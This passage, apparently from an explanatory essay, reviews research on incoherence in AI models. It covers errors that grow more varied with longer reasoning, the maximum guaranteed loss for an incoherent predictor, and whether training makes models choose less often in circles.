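The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. In all these settings, errors became more incoherent, or open-ended answers more varied, as models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

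Harder questions often lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared answers to the same science question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The answers with longer reasoning were much more incoherent but about as accurate. The researchers found the same pattern in software repairs. This doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes incoherence, because incoherence may itself lengthen the reasoning. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4.

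The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. Across Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made less incoherent errors on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Some of that rise may occur because the measure depends on accuracy, since larger models also answered more of the hard questions correctly. Higher accuracy is a harder explanation to apply to the results on reasoning length, because the models were less accurate on the questions that took longer.

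Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. This experiment is closely related to the question of whether training produces a maximiser. However, the networks trained on the optimiser's correct positions and then had to continue from their own slightly wrong ones, so they had no practice in recovering from mistakes. Training that rewards the final result could give them that practice.

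Averaging several answers reduces variance without affecting bias. If variance makes up 80% of the error, averaging eight independent answers cuts the variance to a tenth of the original error, while the bias stays at two tenths. Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, falls from 0.8 to about 0.33. This is easy to do for an exam question, but an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't average eight attempts.

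On Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Hägele and colleagues call the link with task length their most robust finding and the relationship with intelligence inconsistent. They expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. But they can measure bias only where they know the right answer, which they acknowledge limits what they can say about open-ended or hidden goals. For example, a model could give varied answers to physics questions and still favour the same outcome whenever it could.

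### What a bettor could take from an inconsistent predictor

Inconsistent predictions can also lead to a guaranteed loss. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) call a predictor coherent if its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing new data. For example, a forecaster is incoherent if they give rain a 75% chance today but expect to give it a 50% chance on average after tomorrow's measurements. Someone could profit from the difference by trading bets on both predictions.

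Let D be the total variation distance between the two predictions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Reason and colleagues prove that the largest share of its wealth that the predictor can be made to lose for certain is

D / (1 + D).

In the rain example D is 0.25, so the share is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. Suppose the forecaster starts with $100 and accepts any bet at what it considers a fair price:

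1. A bettor sells it a ticket that pays $80 if it rains. At a 75% chance, the forecaster pays $60.
2. The bettor pays the forecaster for a promise to hand over, after the measurements, whatever the forecaster then considers such a ticket worth. The forecaster expects this to be $40 on average, so it charges $40 and now has $80.
3. After the measurements, the forecaster pays what it promised. The bettor uses exactly this amount to buy a ticket from the forecaster that pays $80 if it rains.

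The forecaster now owns one rain ticket and owes the bettor another, so the two cancel out. It ends with $80 whatever the measurements show and whether or not it rains. The bettor can't use larger tickets because Reason and colleagues require the forecaster to have enough money to cover everything it might owe. With $100 tickets, the forecaster would have only $75 after the first two trades but might owe $100. If the same discrepancy kept coming up and the forecaster kept trading, it would have about $11 after ten rounds.

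The bound assumes the predictor trades at its own prices with someone who knows how its predictions will change, so a predictor that refuses such bets loses nothing. The result also concerns beliefs, so it doesn't measure how much a trader could take from a language model with circular preferences between tasks. Reason and colleagues did not experiment on language models, but they cite a 2024 study by Falck and colleagues showing that language models can violate this kind of coherence when they learn from examples in a prompt.

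Their experiments on other predictors show that training for accuracy does not necessarily make them coherent. TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance to make predictions from tables of data, was the most accurate method on seven of eight datasets in at least one of the two versions tested. But on all five classification datasets, it was at least ten times as incoherent, by the researchers' measure, as a standard approximation that was generally less accurate.

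Incoherence can still affect decisions. The researchers had models choose which data to collect next, using two formulas that always agree for a coherent predictor. For eight approximate models, the formulas disagreed on between 26% and 80% of decisions. But how much a disagreement harmed the result depended on the model's accuracy and did not correlate with its incoherence. In a simpler experiment, one formula led a model to collect worse data than random choice, but with the other, the same model did almost as well as an exact method. Changing the formula prevented most of the harm, even though the model's predictions remained incoherent. A selection process that rewarded only good results would then put little pressure on the model to become more coherent.

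### What a correlation with capability cannot show

Selection explains why more capable models choose in circles less often only if circular choices reduced reward in training and the resulting changes made the models more consistent. Comparing finished models cannot establish either step. The 20 models in Wang and colleagues' study differ in size, data, training methods and use of reasoning. The rate of circles on the Quora questions also correlates about as strongly with a model's release date (−0.69) as with its capability, so any change in how companies built models over those years could be responsible.

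The same skill could also improve both scores, because a model that reads both options carefully will do better on exams and be less likely to pick whichever comes first. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models that reason before answering had much less position bias on average than models that don't. Training could then make choices more consistent by teaching models to read more carefully, even if no circular choice reduced reward. The link between consistency and wealth among Dutch households raised the same problem.

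Models may also copy consistency from people. Someone who writes about preferring tea to coffee and coffee to juice will rarely claim to prefer juice to tea, and a network that predicts such text well will reproduce the pattern. To check this, researchers would have to test base models, which have been trained only to predict text. Wang and colleagues had no access to base models, so they couldn't tell which preferences came from that text.

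Ajayi and colleagues tested one base model, the base version of GLM-4.5. It passed only 10.1% of the ladder tests, while the finished model passed 79.5% without reasoning. These pass rates are not directly comparable, because the researchers scored the base model by the probabilities it gave to each answer and the finished model by the answers it chose. Probabilities can show tiny dips that disappear when a model gives the same answer every time. The base model's choices followed the ladders closely overall, with an R² of 0.964 against 0.957 for the finished model, so small dips may account for much of the difference in pass rates.

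Fewer circles would also meet only part of what expected utility requires. A model that ranks 200 questions without a circle could still have circular preferences among gambles over them, as the sheltering robot did with doubled safety scores. Buchanan and Foster studied risk, but their options had only two attributes, and they did not test the Independence axiom.

To measure the effect of training directly, researchers could save copies of one model at several stages and have each copy choose between the same pairs of options, presented in both orders and scored the same way. They could then train two more copies on the same tasks, adding money pumps that reduce reward to only one copy's training. If only that copy stopped choosing in circles, including among options that had never appeared in a pump, the lost reward would be the likely cause.
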